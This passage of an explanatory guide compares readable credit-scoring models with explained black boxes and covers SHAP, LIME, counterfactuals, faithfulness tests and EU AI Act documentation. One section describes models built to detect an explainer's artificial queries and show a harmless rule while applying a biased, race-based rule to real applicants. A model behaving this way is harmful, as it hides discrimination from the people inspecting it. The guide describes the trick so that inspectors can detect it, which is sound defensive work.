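Here p is the probability of default, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that turns one input into an amount to add. The training software learns the shape of every curve from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The bank's curve for debt might show that debt makes no difference up to 20% of income, that the risk then climbs steadily until the odds of default have doubled at 60%, and that debt above 60% adds no further risk. (The curve rises by 0.7 between 20% and 60%, and e^0.7 is about 2.) A loan officer might doubt that the risk stops rising at 60%, and would be right to if the bank had hardly ever lent to people with such debts.

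A developer can also add a few terms that each combine two inputs, and plot each term as a heat map. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used model of this kind.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. The usual alternative is a black box with a post hoc explanation, produced by analysing the finished model. Rudin reasons that if such an explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. Otherwise it is wrong in some cases, and its reader can't tell whether the case at hand is one of them.

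Rudin calls it a "myth" that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, so people who accept that risk may not get better predictions in return. The claim mainly concerns tables whose columns mean something, such as income or age. When Rudin helped predict electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 contest on credit data, the scoring company FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it. A readable additive model won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes.

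The best-known evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. (The records behind the conflict ratios in the section on replicability carry the same name.) COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and its formula is secret. Rudin set it against three rules that predict an arrest within two years:

- the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20;
- or is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences;
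- or has more than three prior offences.

For everyone else, the rules predict no arrest. A program called CORELS found them by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, reports a mean test accuracy of 66.5% for rule lists of this kind and 66.0% for COMPAS. The results varied by nearly two points between test rounds, so the half-point difference does not show that either is more accurate.

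Short rules also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, 73% of forms with 130 answers contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

The well-known COMPAS comparison is only limited evidence against opaque models. By Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The three rules therefore show that the courts gained no accuracy from using a secret formula, but not that a more complicated formula would fail to improve accuracy. The task also leaves little room for any model to excel. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which 400 online participants read short descriptions of defendants and predicted recidivism with 62% accuracy, close to the 65% it reports for COMPAS.

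Rudin also suggests why accurate readable models might exist in many fields. If many different models are almost equally accurate on the same data, at least one of them may well be simple. This is a conjecture, since all of them could be complicated.

### The pneumonia model

The strongest case for readability comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But another program, which learned readable rules, had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

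The pattern was real because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people in greatest danger. The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural network for asthma. But they chose logistic regression instead because they couldn't tell what similar patterns the network had learned, perhaps about pregnant women.

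Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten paired terms on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It had an AUROC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but this time the researchers could see the term and delete or redraw it. Other graphs showed quirks in the records. The heart-rate graph had no patients between 40 and 120 beats a minute, because the hospitals had entered normal rates as zero.

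Accuracy tests could not have exposed the asthma rule, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. Deleting the rule might even lower the AUROC. Somebody had to read the model and know enough medicine to object, and the asthma error was easy to recognize. The model also gave a lower risk to patients with a history of chest pain, but Caruana and colleagues could only suspect the same cause. A bank could make a similar mistake if its staff had closely monitored loans to the self-employed, since a model might then learn that self-employment itself is safe.

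### Where readable models fall short

A single pixel or sound sample means little alone, so a scorecard for images or speech would be useless, and deep neural networks perform far better on such data. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training data, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were based on. The user can see which parts matched, but the network also learned what counts as similar, and that may be as hard to follow as the original network. The bank faces the same difficulty with free text. If a language model reads the payslips, people can see how an additive model uses the resulting income figure, but nobody can follow how the language model arrived at it.

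Even when the data is in a table, the inputs may not be readable. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, notes that preparing the data can change what an input means. A scorecard line such as "spending component 3 above 0.4: 2 points" is easy to apply, but a reader can't tell from it what kind of spending earns the points. A readable model may also be unfair. *findr* (2026), a paper on credit risk, points out that accurate, readable models can still treat protected groups systematically differently.

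Readable models such as rule lists, trees and additive models become harder to follow as they grow, as *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) observes about financial decisions. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs, and Rudin cites research finding that people can hold about seven things in mind at once. A loan officer could check each of the bank's 40 curves but could not picture them all together. Individual graphs can also be hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, finds the paired terms of EBMs and similar models too irregular to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts every paired term to one smooth hump, and on six data sets it predicted about as well as standard additive models.

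The most serious objection to choosing a readable model is that a small gain in accuracy can save lives. The Michigan hospitals in the Epic study had 2,552 patients with sepsis, so an alarm that caught two more in every hundred would have identified about 51 more people. Giving that up for a model that doctors can read would be hard to justify. Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021), in *Machine learning in medicine*, nevertheless argue that interpretability should have primacy alongside empirical testing, partly because legal precedents on negligence are hard to apply when a machine's recommendation has the standing of a human instruction. The pneumonia case supports a narrower reply. The neural network's nine-point lead came from records shaped by past treatment, so nobody knows how much of that lead would have remained in practice.

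*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) challenges Rudin. Its black box had an AUROC of 0.917 and its additive model 0.900, and it concludes that a black box with explanations keeps the extra accuracy and loses little of what the readable model would have shown. But during the work, the researchers caught a bug that had reversed one tool's explanations, which supports Rudin's warning that the developer of a black box with an explanation has two models to debug.

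### How large the gap is

*Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that regulated consumer lenders still mostly use scorecards based on logistic regression. It cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which ensembles gained three to five AUROC points, similar to the gain from the bank's trees. More recent tests that include explainable boosting machines (EBMs) give different results.

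Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 types of model on 51 data sets. On their overall rating, the EBM scored 1,292 and the leading neural network 1,569, which means that the leader should win about 83% of direct comparisons. A rating of this kind counts wins, however narrow, so the AUROCs are more useful to a lender:

| Data set | Logistic regression | EBM | Best model | EBM's gap to best, in points |
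|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.2 |
| Home equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 | 0.2 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 | 0.4 |
| German credit | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.9 |
| Coupons offered to drivers | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 | 4.5 |

On the first three credit data sets, the EBM closed about nine-tenths of the distance between logistic regression and the best model. So most of a lender's gain from replacing logistic regression seems to come from curves and a few pairs of inputs, which people can still inspect. The German results varied by about two points between test rounds, so the gap there may be due to chance.

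Outside credit, the gap can be large. The EBM was well behind on the coupon data, and its error in predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections was 80% larger than the best model's. Rudin's claim therefore holds up well for credit data but poorly as a general rule for tabular data.

The benchmark has two limitations. Erickson and colleagues average several versions of each model, so a single EBM with one set of curves might do slightly worse. They also leave out data that change over time, such as lending data.

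Results for the simplest models are less encouraging. *XNNTab* (2025) compared logistic regression and single decision trees with three kinds of black box on seven data sets. The best black box beat the better simple model by 1.5 to 19 points of F1-score, averaged over the classes. A provider that tries only a scorecard and a tree may therefore conclude too soon that it needs a black box.

Pretrained models for tables, such as TabPFN, have since raised the standard for opaque models. Their developers train them on many artificial data sets. The models then use a new table's past cases to make predictions, without the usual training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN outscored XGBoost, a leading program for building ensembles of trees, by an average of 0.026 over 49 data sets (95% interval 0.010 to 0.047). In TabArena, though, TabPFN's second version could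 handle only 10,000 training cases, and the bank has 120,000.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, made tabular foundation models partly readable without losing performance on 55 data sets. Their version predicts by taking a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. A loan officer could therefore see which past borrowers counted most towards a score. But the opaque part of the model still affects the weights, and the bank could hardly show an applicant other customers' files.

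### Measuring the gap and recording the choice

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's strict rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they have proved that no readable model is similarly accurate. A provider can rarely prove this, however long it searches. Rudin's weaker proposal, that organisations introducing black boxes must report the accuracy of readable alternatives, is workable. The AI Act doesn't expressly require such a report, but the trade-off entry in Annex IV is a natural place for it.

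*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, moving up through additive ones and measuring the gain in performance. When the bank does this on its 10,000 test applicants, the additive model gets an AUROC of 0.80, so the gap to the trees is one point instead of five. Because both models scored the same people, the bank should bootstrap the difference between their AUROCs, using the same redraws for both, rather than compare their separate margins of about 0.02. This gives a gap of 0.010, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.018, so the trees do rank applicants slightly better.

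How much that is worth depends on the decisions. If each model flags 1,300 people, the trees catch 350 defaulters and the additive model catches 342. At the bank's own error costs, those eight extra cases are worth 8 × (€5,000 + €300) = €42,400. The two models disagree about 40 of the 500 defaulters, so the 95% interval for the difference is roughly −4 to 20 defaulters, or a loss of €21,000 to a gain of €106,000. The test therefore doesn't show that the trees save any money at this cut-off.

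The provider should also record who gains and who pays. The bank would receive nearly all of the €42,400, although eight applicants would also escape a wrongful flag. The cost of opacity falls on the 1,300 people it flags, who can get only an approximate reason, and on the loan officers who must defend it. On these figures the additive model looks like the better choice. A bank that keeps the trees should expect an inspector to ask why, and its entry should make the question easy to ask: *On the same 10,000 applicants, AUROC was 0.76 for a twelve-line scorecard, 0.80 for an additive model with 40 curves and 0.81 for the trees. The trees' lead over the additive model was 0.010 (95% interval 0.002–0.018). They caught 8 more defaulters (−4 to 20), worth about €42,000, mostly to the bank. The people we flag bear the cost, because we can give them only an approximate reason. We kept the trees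 for version 3.2. We will run the additive model beside them for a year and then decide again.*

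## Explaining a black box and testing the explanation against the model

The bank kept its 600-tree model, so its loan officers need a post hoc explanation. According to the technical file, the screen shows the five inputs that moved each score most, beside the score. This is a claim about the model that the bank can check. Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model did, whether or not the model was right. If the model penalises people for a bad reason, a faithful explanation will show that reason.

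*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) names three kinds of explanation that financial firms use. SHAP and LIME score each input's influence on one prediction. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have altered the decision. SHAP is widespread in credit risk, while LIME has appeared in prototypes.

### One refusal, explained three ways

A much smaller scoring model might have only two inputs (all figures for it and for the bank are illustrative). A higher score means more risk, and the lender refuses anyone who scores 25 or more.

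| | No debt | Existing debt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 10 | 30 |
| Low income | 20 | 60 |

An applicant with a low income and an existing debt scores 60. How much of that comes from each fact?

SHAP uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. The method starts from a reference person, here someone with neither problem, and switches the facts to the applicant's values one at a time. If income comes first, the score goes from 10 to 20 to 60, so income adds 10 and debt adds 40. If debt comes first, it goes from 10 to 30 to 60, so debt adds 20 and income adds 30. Averaging over the two orders gives 20 for income and 30 for debt, which add up to the full difference of 50 between the applicant's score and the reference person's.

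With n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all others have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With 40 inputs there are too many sets to try, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values from a sample. For tree models, an algorithm called TreeSHAP uses the model's structure to calculate exact values quickly, so the bank doesn't need to sample.

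Now suppose the reference person already has a low income. The applicant doesn't differ from her in income, so income gets 0 points and debt gets 60 − 20 = 40. For the same applicant and the same model, one lender could truthfully report that low income added 20 points and another that it added nothing, so the file must state which reference person was used.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons to give refused applicants. To illustrate it, the researchers compared each applicant with a favourable reference profile, at the 75th percentile of every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval line, because the explanation should show where the applicant fell short of approval. A comparison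 with an excellent customer may instead list weaknesses that many approved customers share.

Most programs use a group of people as the reference and average over them. When the program replaces the applicant's debt, it can draw the new value from everyone in the group or only from people whose other facts resemble hers. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two methods give the same result only when the inputs are independent. Drawing from everyone creates some odd combinations of facts, but it is the safer choice for describing the model itself, because drawing from similar people can give credit to an input the model never uses if that input is correlated with one the model does use.

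LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the model near one applicant. The program invents many variants of her application, asks the model to score them, and gives more weight to the variants that resemble her. It then fits a simple linear formula g to the scores by minimising

Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for using many inputs, where w(z) = exp(−distance(x, z)² / σ²)

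Here f is the model, x is the applicant, z is a variant, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The small example has only four possible applicants. If LIME weights all four equally, it gives income 20 and debt 30, the same as SHAP. Its formula predicts scores of 5, 25, 35 and 55, each 5 points off the true scores of 10, 20, 30 and 60. If each changed fact halves a variant's weight, the coefficients become about 23 and 33. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 30 and 40, which is exact for the applicant and for anyone who differs from her in one fact. But that formula would give −10 to somebody with neither problem, whose true score is 10. The width of the neighbourhood is a setting, and many users leave it at the default.

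A counterfactual explanation, in the form Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, is the nearest application that the model would have accepted:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < 25

Without the debt, the applicant's score would be 20, and the lender would approve her. If she had a normal income but the same debt, her score would be 30, and the lender would still refuse her. The Shapley values don't show this. A reader who subtracted the 30 points that SHAP assigns to debt would expect a score of 30 and a refusal.

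Counterfactuals also depend on choices. If the cut-off were 35, either change would be enough, and the program would need a rule for whether clearing a debt is "nearer" than earning more. The program may also suggest changing one fact while the others stay fixed, when in real life they would change together.

### Explanations that change when they should not

LIME generates its variants at random, so a second run can give the same applicant different reasons. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) notes this weakness in its account of credit scoring. Fixing the seed makes the result repeatable but no more reliable, because the seed is still arbitrary. The provider should instead run the explainer perhaps 20 times with different seeds and report how often the list of reasons changes.

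The stability of explanations depends on the model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) rated LIME explanations on German credit data, using its own stability index. Explanations of a random forest scored 0.79, and those of LightGBM, which builds its trees one after another as the bank's software does, scored 0.64. SHAP did better than LIME in a synthetic test in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). But *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) rated both methods as highly unstable when applied to a neural network on two financial datasets, and left them out of its main analysis for that reason.

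Exact SHAP values avoid the randomness of sampling, but they can still change when the bank retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, no method can rank them all in a way that is both faithful to each model and stable across retraining. The proof is short, and a computer has checked it. Two inputs may carry almost the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Training can then produce two equally good models, one relying more on income and the other more on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income above the ratio for the first model and below it for the second, so it can't be the same for both.

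The effect is large in practice. On a data set of breast tumours, Caraker and colleagues found that two nearly identical measurements, the perimeter and area of the largest cells, swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Correlated inputs rarely swap unless they are also similar in importance. Another strongly correlated pair, one clearly more important than the other, swapped only 2% of the time. Some of the instability came from using a different test set for each model. With a fixed test set, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%.

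To find unstable pairs, the researchers train M models, record the difference in importance between two inputs in each, and calculate

Z = |mean difference| / (standard deviation / √M)

They call a pair stable once Z reaches 1.96, which is too generous. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of models that reverse the average order is Φ(−|mean| / standard deviation), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this share doesn't shrink as M grows. Suppose that across the bank's 100 retrained versions, income scores 0.05 higher than the debt ratio on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Z is 3.3, well above the threshold, but about 37% of the versions put the ratio first, and the bank should report that share.

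Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the explanations of at least 25 models, which brought reversals below 1% on artificial data. On the tumour data, averages of 25 models still reversed the difficult pair 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero at 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they probably had no other average to compare it with. An averaged explanation also describes 25 models when only one of them scored the applicant. It seems better for a lender to explain the model in use, present the two inputs as a group, and note that their order within the group is arbitrary.

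### When two methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues gave the disagreement problem its name in a 2022 paper, which compared six explanation methods and found that they often gave different reasons for the same prediction. One of their measures is easy to apply:

feature agreement = number of inputs in both top-k lists / k

If SHAP and LIME share three of their top five reasons for a refusal, agreement is 0.6.

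Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct, because each measures importance against its own reference, neighbourhood and rule for sharing credit. The small scorer supports their argument, since error-free calculations gave income and debt figures of 20 and 30, 0 and 40, and 30 and 40. An explanation is therefore not necessarily wrong when methods disagree, and because two methods can share a flaw, their agreement is only weak evidence that it is right.

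A provider who can choose among several correct explanations may choose the most convenient one. A lender that would rather not mention an applicant's low income could pick a reference person who also has a low income. The file should record the method, its version, the reference and the settings, and the date the provider fixed them. If two methods disagree about an applicant, the loan officer can change the disputed input and rerun the scorer.

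### Explanations that ignore the model, and models that fool explainers

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network's output. The test replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of its training remained. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps, because they were tracing the outlines of objects, which look convincing whatever the network does. Simple gradient maps changed, so they passed the test.

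The bank can adapt another of the paper's tests by randomly reassigning the recorded defaults among borrowers, retraining the trees on the shuffled data and explaining the same applicants again. If the screen still lists the same reasons as before, the explainer's output reflects the applicants or the bank's expectations rather than the scorer.

Deliberate deception is harder to catch. SHAP and LIME both ask the model about artificial applicants, and some of these could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that take advantage of this:

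- if the application looks real, apply the biased rule;
- if it looks artificial, apply a harmless rule.

The model applies the biased rule to real people, but mostly applies the harmless one to the inputs the explainer tests. In a test on the COMPAS records, the biased rule used only race, yet the explanations often gave an irrelevant input as the main reason. Calculating SHAP values exactly does not prevent this, because SHAP by definition mixes one person's facts with another's. The provider can also influence the result through the data. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Hwang and colleagues on how sensitive SHAP is to the way inputs are represented, for instance whether age appears in years or in bands.

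An inspector who receives only explanations can't detect any of this. With access to the model and some real applications, she can match applicants who differ mainly in one input, compare their scores, and see whether the difference fits the explanations. The check is also useful when the provider is honest, because the SHAP values depend partly on scores for impossible applicants. The bank's trees were not trained on such applicants, so those scores are arbitrary.

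### What the impossibility results rule out

The best-known theoretical result is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024), which proves that SHAP and other methods with two common properties, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing at showing a user how a model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

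Suppose a model's only input is debt as a share of income. An applicant who owes 50% scores 60, and the reference person, who owes 20%, scores 10. Completeness forces the attribution for debt to equal the difference between the scores, which is 50. If the applicant cut her debt to 45%, her score would fall to 50 in one model that fits these two scores and rise to 65 in another. The attribution is 50 in both models, so nobody could use it to advise her whether to repay a little. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

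The theorem assumes that the model could take almost any shape between the applicant and the reference, which is realistic for neural networks, and that the user has only the attribution from which to infer how the model behaves near the applicant. If either assumption fails, the theorem no longer applies. A bank can rule out the strange second model by training its trees so that more debt never lowers the risk. It can also run the scorer at 45% and check the result. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that once the user has defined a concrete question, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than more complex attribution methods.

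The theorem shows that SHAP *can* fail in this way, but doesn't estimate how often it does for a given model. It also doesn't show that completeness and linearity are incompatible, although Caraker and colleagues summarize it that way. LIME generally lacks completeness (its equal-weight formula for the small scorer gave 55 instead of 60), so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but that is no reason to trust it more than SHAP.

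*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that even for some extremely simple functions, a single group of correlated inputs is enough to make attributions fail if they give each input its own number. Attributions to groups of inputs can succeed in these cases, which is another reason to group income with the debt ratio. In 2025 Günther and colleagues showed that users can learn something about a model from local attributions only if the model is simple enough, and they offered Explanation Cards in response.

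### Explanation Cards

Günther and colleagues proposed Explanation Cards in 2026. Each card is a short text or chart that accompanies an explanation and states which conclusions a reader may draw from it. The provider has to work this out, because the reader can't see the model.

They start from what people naturally assume. Suppose a bank tells a 32-year-old to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She might save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34, assuming that having more than $14,000 wouldn't hurt and that being two years older won't matter. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people the same advice. A complicated model can violate all of these assumptions, and the counterfactual would still be formally correct.

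For a decision tree trained on old German credit data, the card starts with advice for a refused applicant, which is to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it. It then lists the conditions, starting with the fact that the advice holds for any higher amount as long as she doesn't open a checking account. Her housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might. Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings would get the same advice. Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual carries information about the model if it holds throughout such a region, and carries none if it is unstable around both the suggested change and the applicant.

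Their card for SHAP is meant for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. In one example, the SHAP value for age rises with age across similar patients, so the doctor would expect this patient's predicted risk to rise as he gets older. It falls instead, because changing his age also changes the SHAP values of his other inputs. The card therefore shows a band around the plot, made by varying the age of each of the 50 most similar patients while keeping everything else fixed. The band spans the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction. If it is narrow, the doctor can read the plot as showing how predicted risk changes with age, but the card includes a warning against this if the band is wide. The problem doesn't arise for an additive model like the one the bank tested, since each SHAP value is the height of that input's curve above or below its average.

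The proposal is useful because it makes the provider look for the conditions under which an explanation fails. It has not been tested on users, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether the cards reduce misreadings. The loan card also covered an easy case. A single tree divides applicants into boxes, so the bank can read the region in which advice holds from its branches. With 600 trees, the bank would have to search for such a region or test it by sampling. If it tries 10,000 random variants within the region and the advice fails for none, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This guarantee is weaker than the one a single tree allows, but still respectable, and the bank should state on the card which kind it is giving.

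### Scoring ten methods against the Act

A provider might prefer to pick a method that someone has already judged suitable. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, published such a ranking in April 2026. They scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, four of which appear here:

| Method | What it produces | No false reasons | No missing reasons | Stability | Resists manipulation |
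|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A contribution for each input | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| LIME | A linear formula for one case | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| CEM | The smallest sets of present and absent facts behind a decision | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Anchors | A short rule that nearly always fixes the decision | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Decision tree | A tree that imitates the model | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
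| RuleFit | Weighted rules that imitate the model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| RuleSHAP | RuleFit guided by SHAP values | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| PDP | The average effect of an input, as a curve | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| ICE | The same curve for each person | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A legal expert on the team decided which properties each part of the Act requires, and a formula combined the scores into a number from 0 to 1. SHAP ranked first for every part assessed, with 0.76 for the technical file under Article 11 and Annex IV, ahead of RuleSHAP at 0.73, and 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14, on transparency and human oversight. Methods that explain only single decisions, such as LIME and DiCE, don't qualify for the technical file in this scheme, because Sovrano and colleagues read Annex IV as requiring information about the system as a whole.

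The scores are expert judgements, not measurements. ChatGPT produced the first draft, and the researchers then compared it with the literature and changed every score. They say the results are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and don't prove legal compliance.

The ranking is also sensitive to the 1-to-5 scores, which are less certain than the legal weights. The researchers varied the weights by up to 0.2 and found that the order held, but they didn't vary the scores. If SHAP's stability score were 3 instead of 4, its result for the technical file would drop to 0.72 and RuleSHAP would lead. Given the findings on retraining and on neural networks, a 3 would be easy to defend. The formula also divides each score by five, so a method that lacks a property altogether still gets 0.2 for it.

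The bank can use the ranking to decide which methods to try, and LIME's low scores are a fair reason to choose another method. But it would be a mistake to cite the ranking in the file as evidence that SHAP explains Scorer 3.2 faithfully, because the ranking is not based on tests of Scorer 3.2.

### Tests to report in the file

To find out whether an explanation is faithful, the provider changes the inputs and watches what the model does. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight published tests of this kind and found that they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests make it clear why. If R is the set of inputs that the explanation names,

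comprehensiveness = score − score after replacing the inputs in R

sufficiency = score − score after replacing everything except R

A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model adds 50 points if an applicant has a missed payment, a court judgment, or both. For an applicant with both, an explanation might name only the missed payment. Replacing the missed payment doesn't change the score, because the judgment still adds the 50 points, so the explanation fails completely on comprehensiveness. It passes perfectly on sufficiency, because keeping the missed payment and replacing everything else preserves all 50 points.

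Another test, infidelity, averages the squared gap between the change in score that the attributions predict and the change that occurs. In the small scorer, SHAP's attributions of 20 and 30 are each 10 points too low when one fact is removed and exactly right when both are, so the average squared gap is 67. LIME's narrow version, with 30 and 40, is right for each single fact but 20 points too high for both, which gives a worse average of 133. If the test removes only one fact at a time, LIME does better, with 0 to SHAP's 100.

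Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test of an explanation depends on its claim. The bank's screen lists five inputs as having moved the score most, so the central test is to replace those five. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sensibly adds that the tester should state a tolerance and use changes of a kind found in the model's training data. The bank therefore takes its replacement values from real applicants just below the cut-off and sets its tolerance limits before testing.

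| Test on 1,000 flagged applicants | Pass | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Add the contributions to the reference score | Total matches the applicant's score, apart from rounding | The tool explained another version or used another scale |
| Run the explainer 20 times | Same five inputs every time | The list depends on chance |
| Replace the five inputs, then five others at random | The five lower the risk more in at least 95% of trials | The screen names the wrong inputs |
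| Keep the five and replace the other 35 | At least 90% of applicants are still flagged | Five reasons are too few |
| Replace one input at a time | Actual change is within a fifth of the contribution for 90% of inputs shown | Officers can't read a contribution as the effect of a change |
| Retrain on shuffled outcomes | On average, at most two of the five inputs stay on the list | The explainer ignores the model |
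| Explain 100 retrained versions | Fewer than 10% reverse the order of any two listed inputs | The order is arbitrary, so the inputs belong in a group |
| Compare matched real applicants | Differences in score fit the explanations | The model treats artificial cases differently |

The bank's results could read: *TreeSHAP, reference group of 500 applicants just below the cut-off, contributions in log-odds. The explanations passed six of the eight tests. When we replaced one input at a time, only 71% of the contributions were within the limit. Across retrained versions, income and the debt ratio changed places 37% of the time.*

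The second failure is easy to fix by showing income and the debt ratio on the screen as one item, with their joint contribution. The other failure comes from how SHAP divides joint effects, and it can hide an important factor. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 by themselves, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP assigns 2 to each factor in the pair, so a list of the two main reasons names missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the log-odds by 4, more than any other single correction. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, nothing on the screen would prompt the officer to check it.

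The bank can fix this by running the scorer 40 more times for each flagged applicant, replacing one input each time, and showing the largest actual changes in score beside the SHAP list. The extra runs take a fraction of a second. These runs can also miss reasons. In the earlier example, where either the missed payment or the court judgment was enough on its own, they would give both zero, while SHAP would give each 25. An officer who sees both columns is therefore less likely to miss a reason than one who sees either alone.

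## Explaining a system built on a large language model

Suppose the bank adds a language model to its scoring software (the bank's figures are again illustrative). The model reads the payslips, bank statements and letters that applicants upload, passes the income and debts it finds to the trees, and drafts a recommendation for the loan officer. Another company trained the model and rents it out through an interface. The bank could retrain its trees a hundred times to test an explanation, but it can't retrain the language model or see its parameters. The input is also now pages of free text instead of 40 facts.

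The bank is still the provider of the high-risk system and must write the technical file for all of it. The other company, called the model company here, has separate duties under the AI Act as the provider of a general-purpose AI model. Such a model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and others can build it into their own systems. If the bank bought a finished document reader from a software house, the software house would deal with the model company and face the same gaps.

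### What the model company must document and pass on

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for the model company. The company must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on its model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The information for firms like the bank must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act.

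The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists modest minimum contents for that information, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data. The list does not include test results, although the bank has to declare the accuracy of a system that depends on this model. Authorities have no general right to detailed results either. Article 53 mentions evaluation results in passing, but the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page, a copy of the annex on documentation for authorities, details them only for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause harm on the scale of the whole EU market.

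Most model companies can show compliance through the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which comes with a template, the *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes beside each item mark who may receive it:

| Item | Authorities, on request | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description | The same description |
| Number of parameters | Exact figure for the EU's AI Office, a range for national authorities | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion |
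| Origin of the training data | Categories, and how the company obtained and selected the data | Categories only, such as web crawling |
| Main design choices in training, with reasons | Yes | No |
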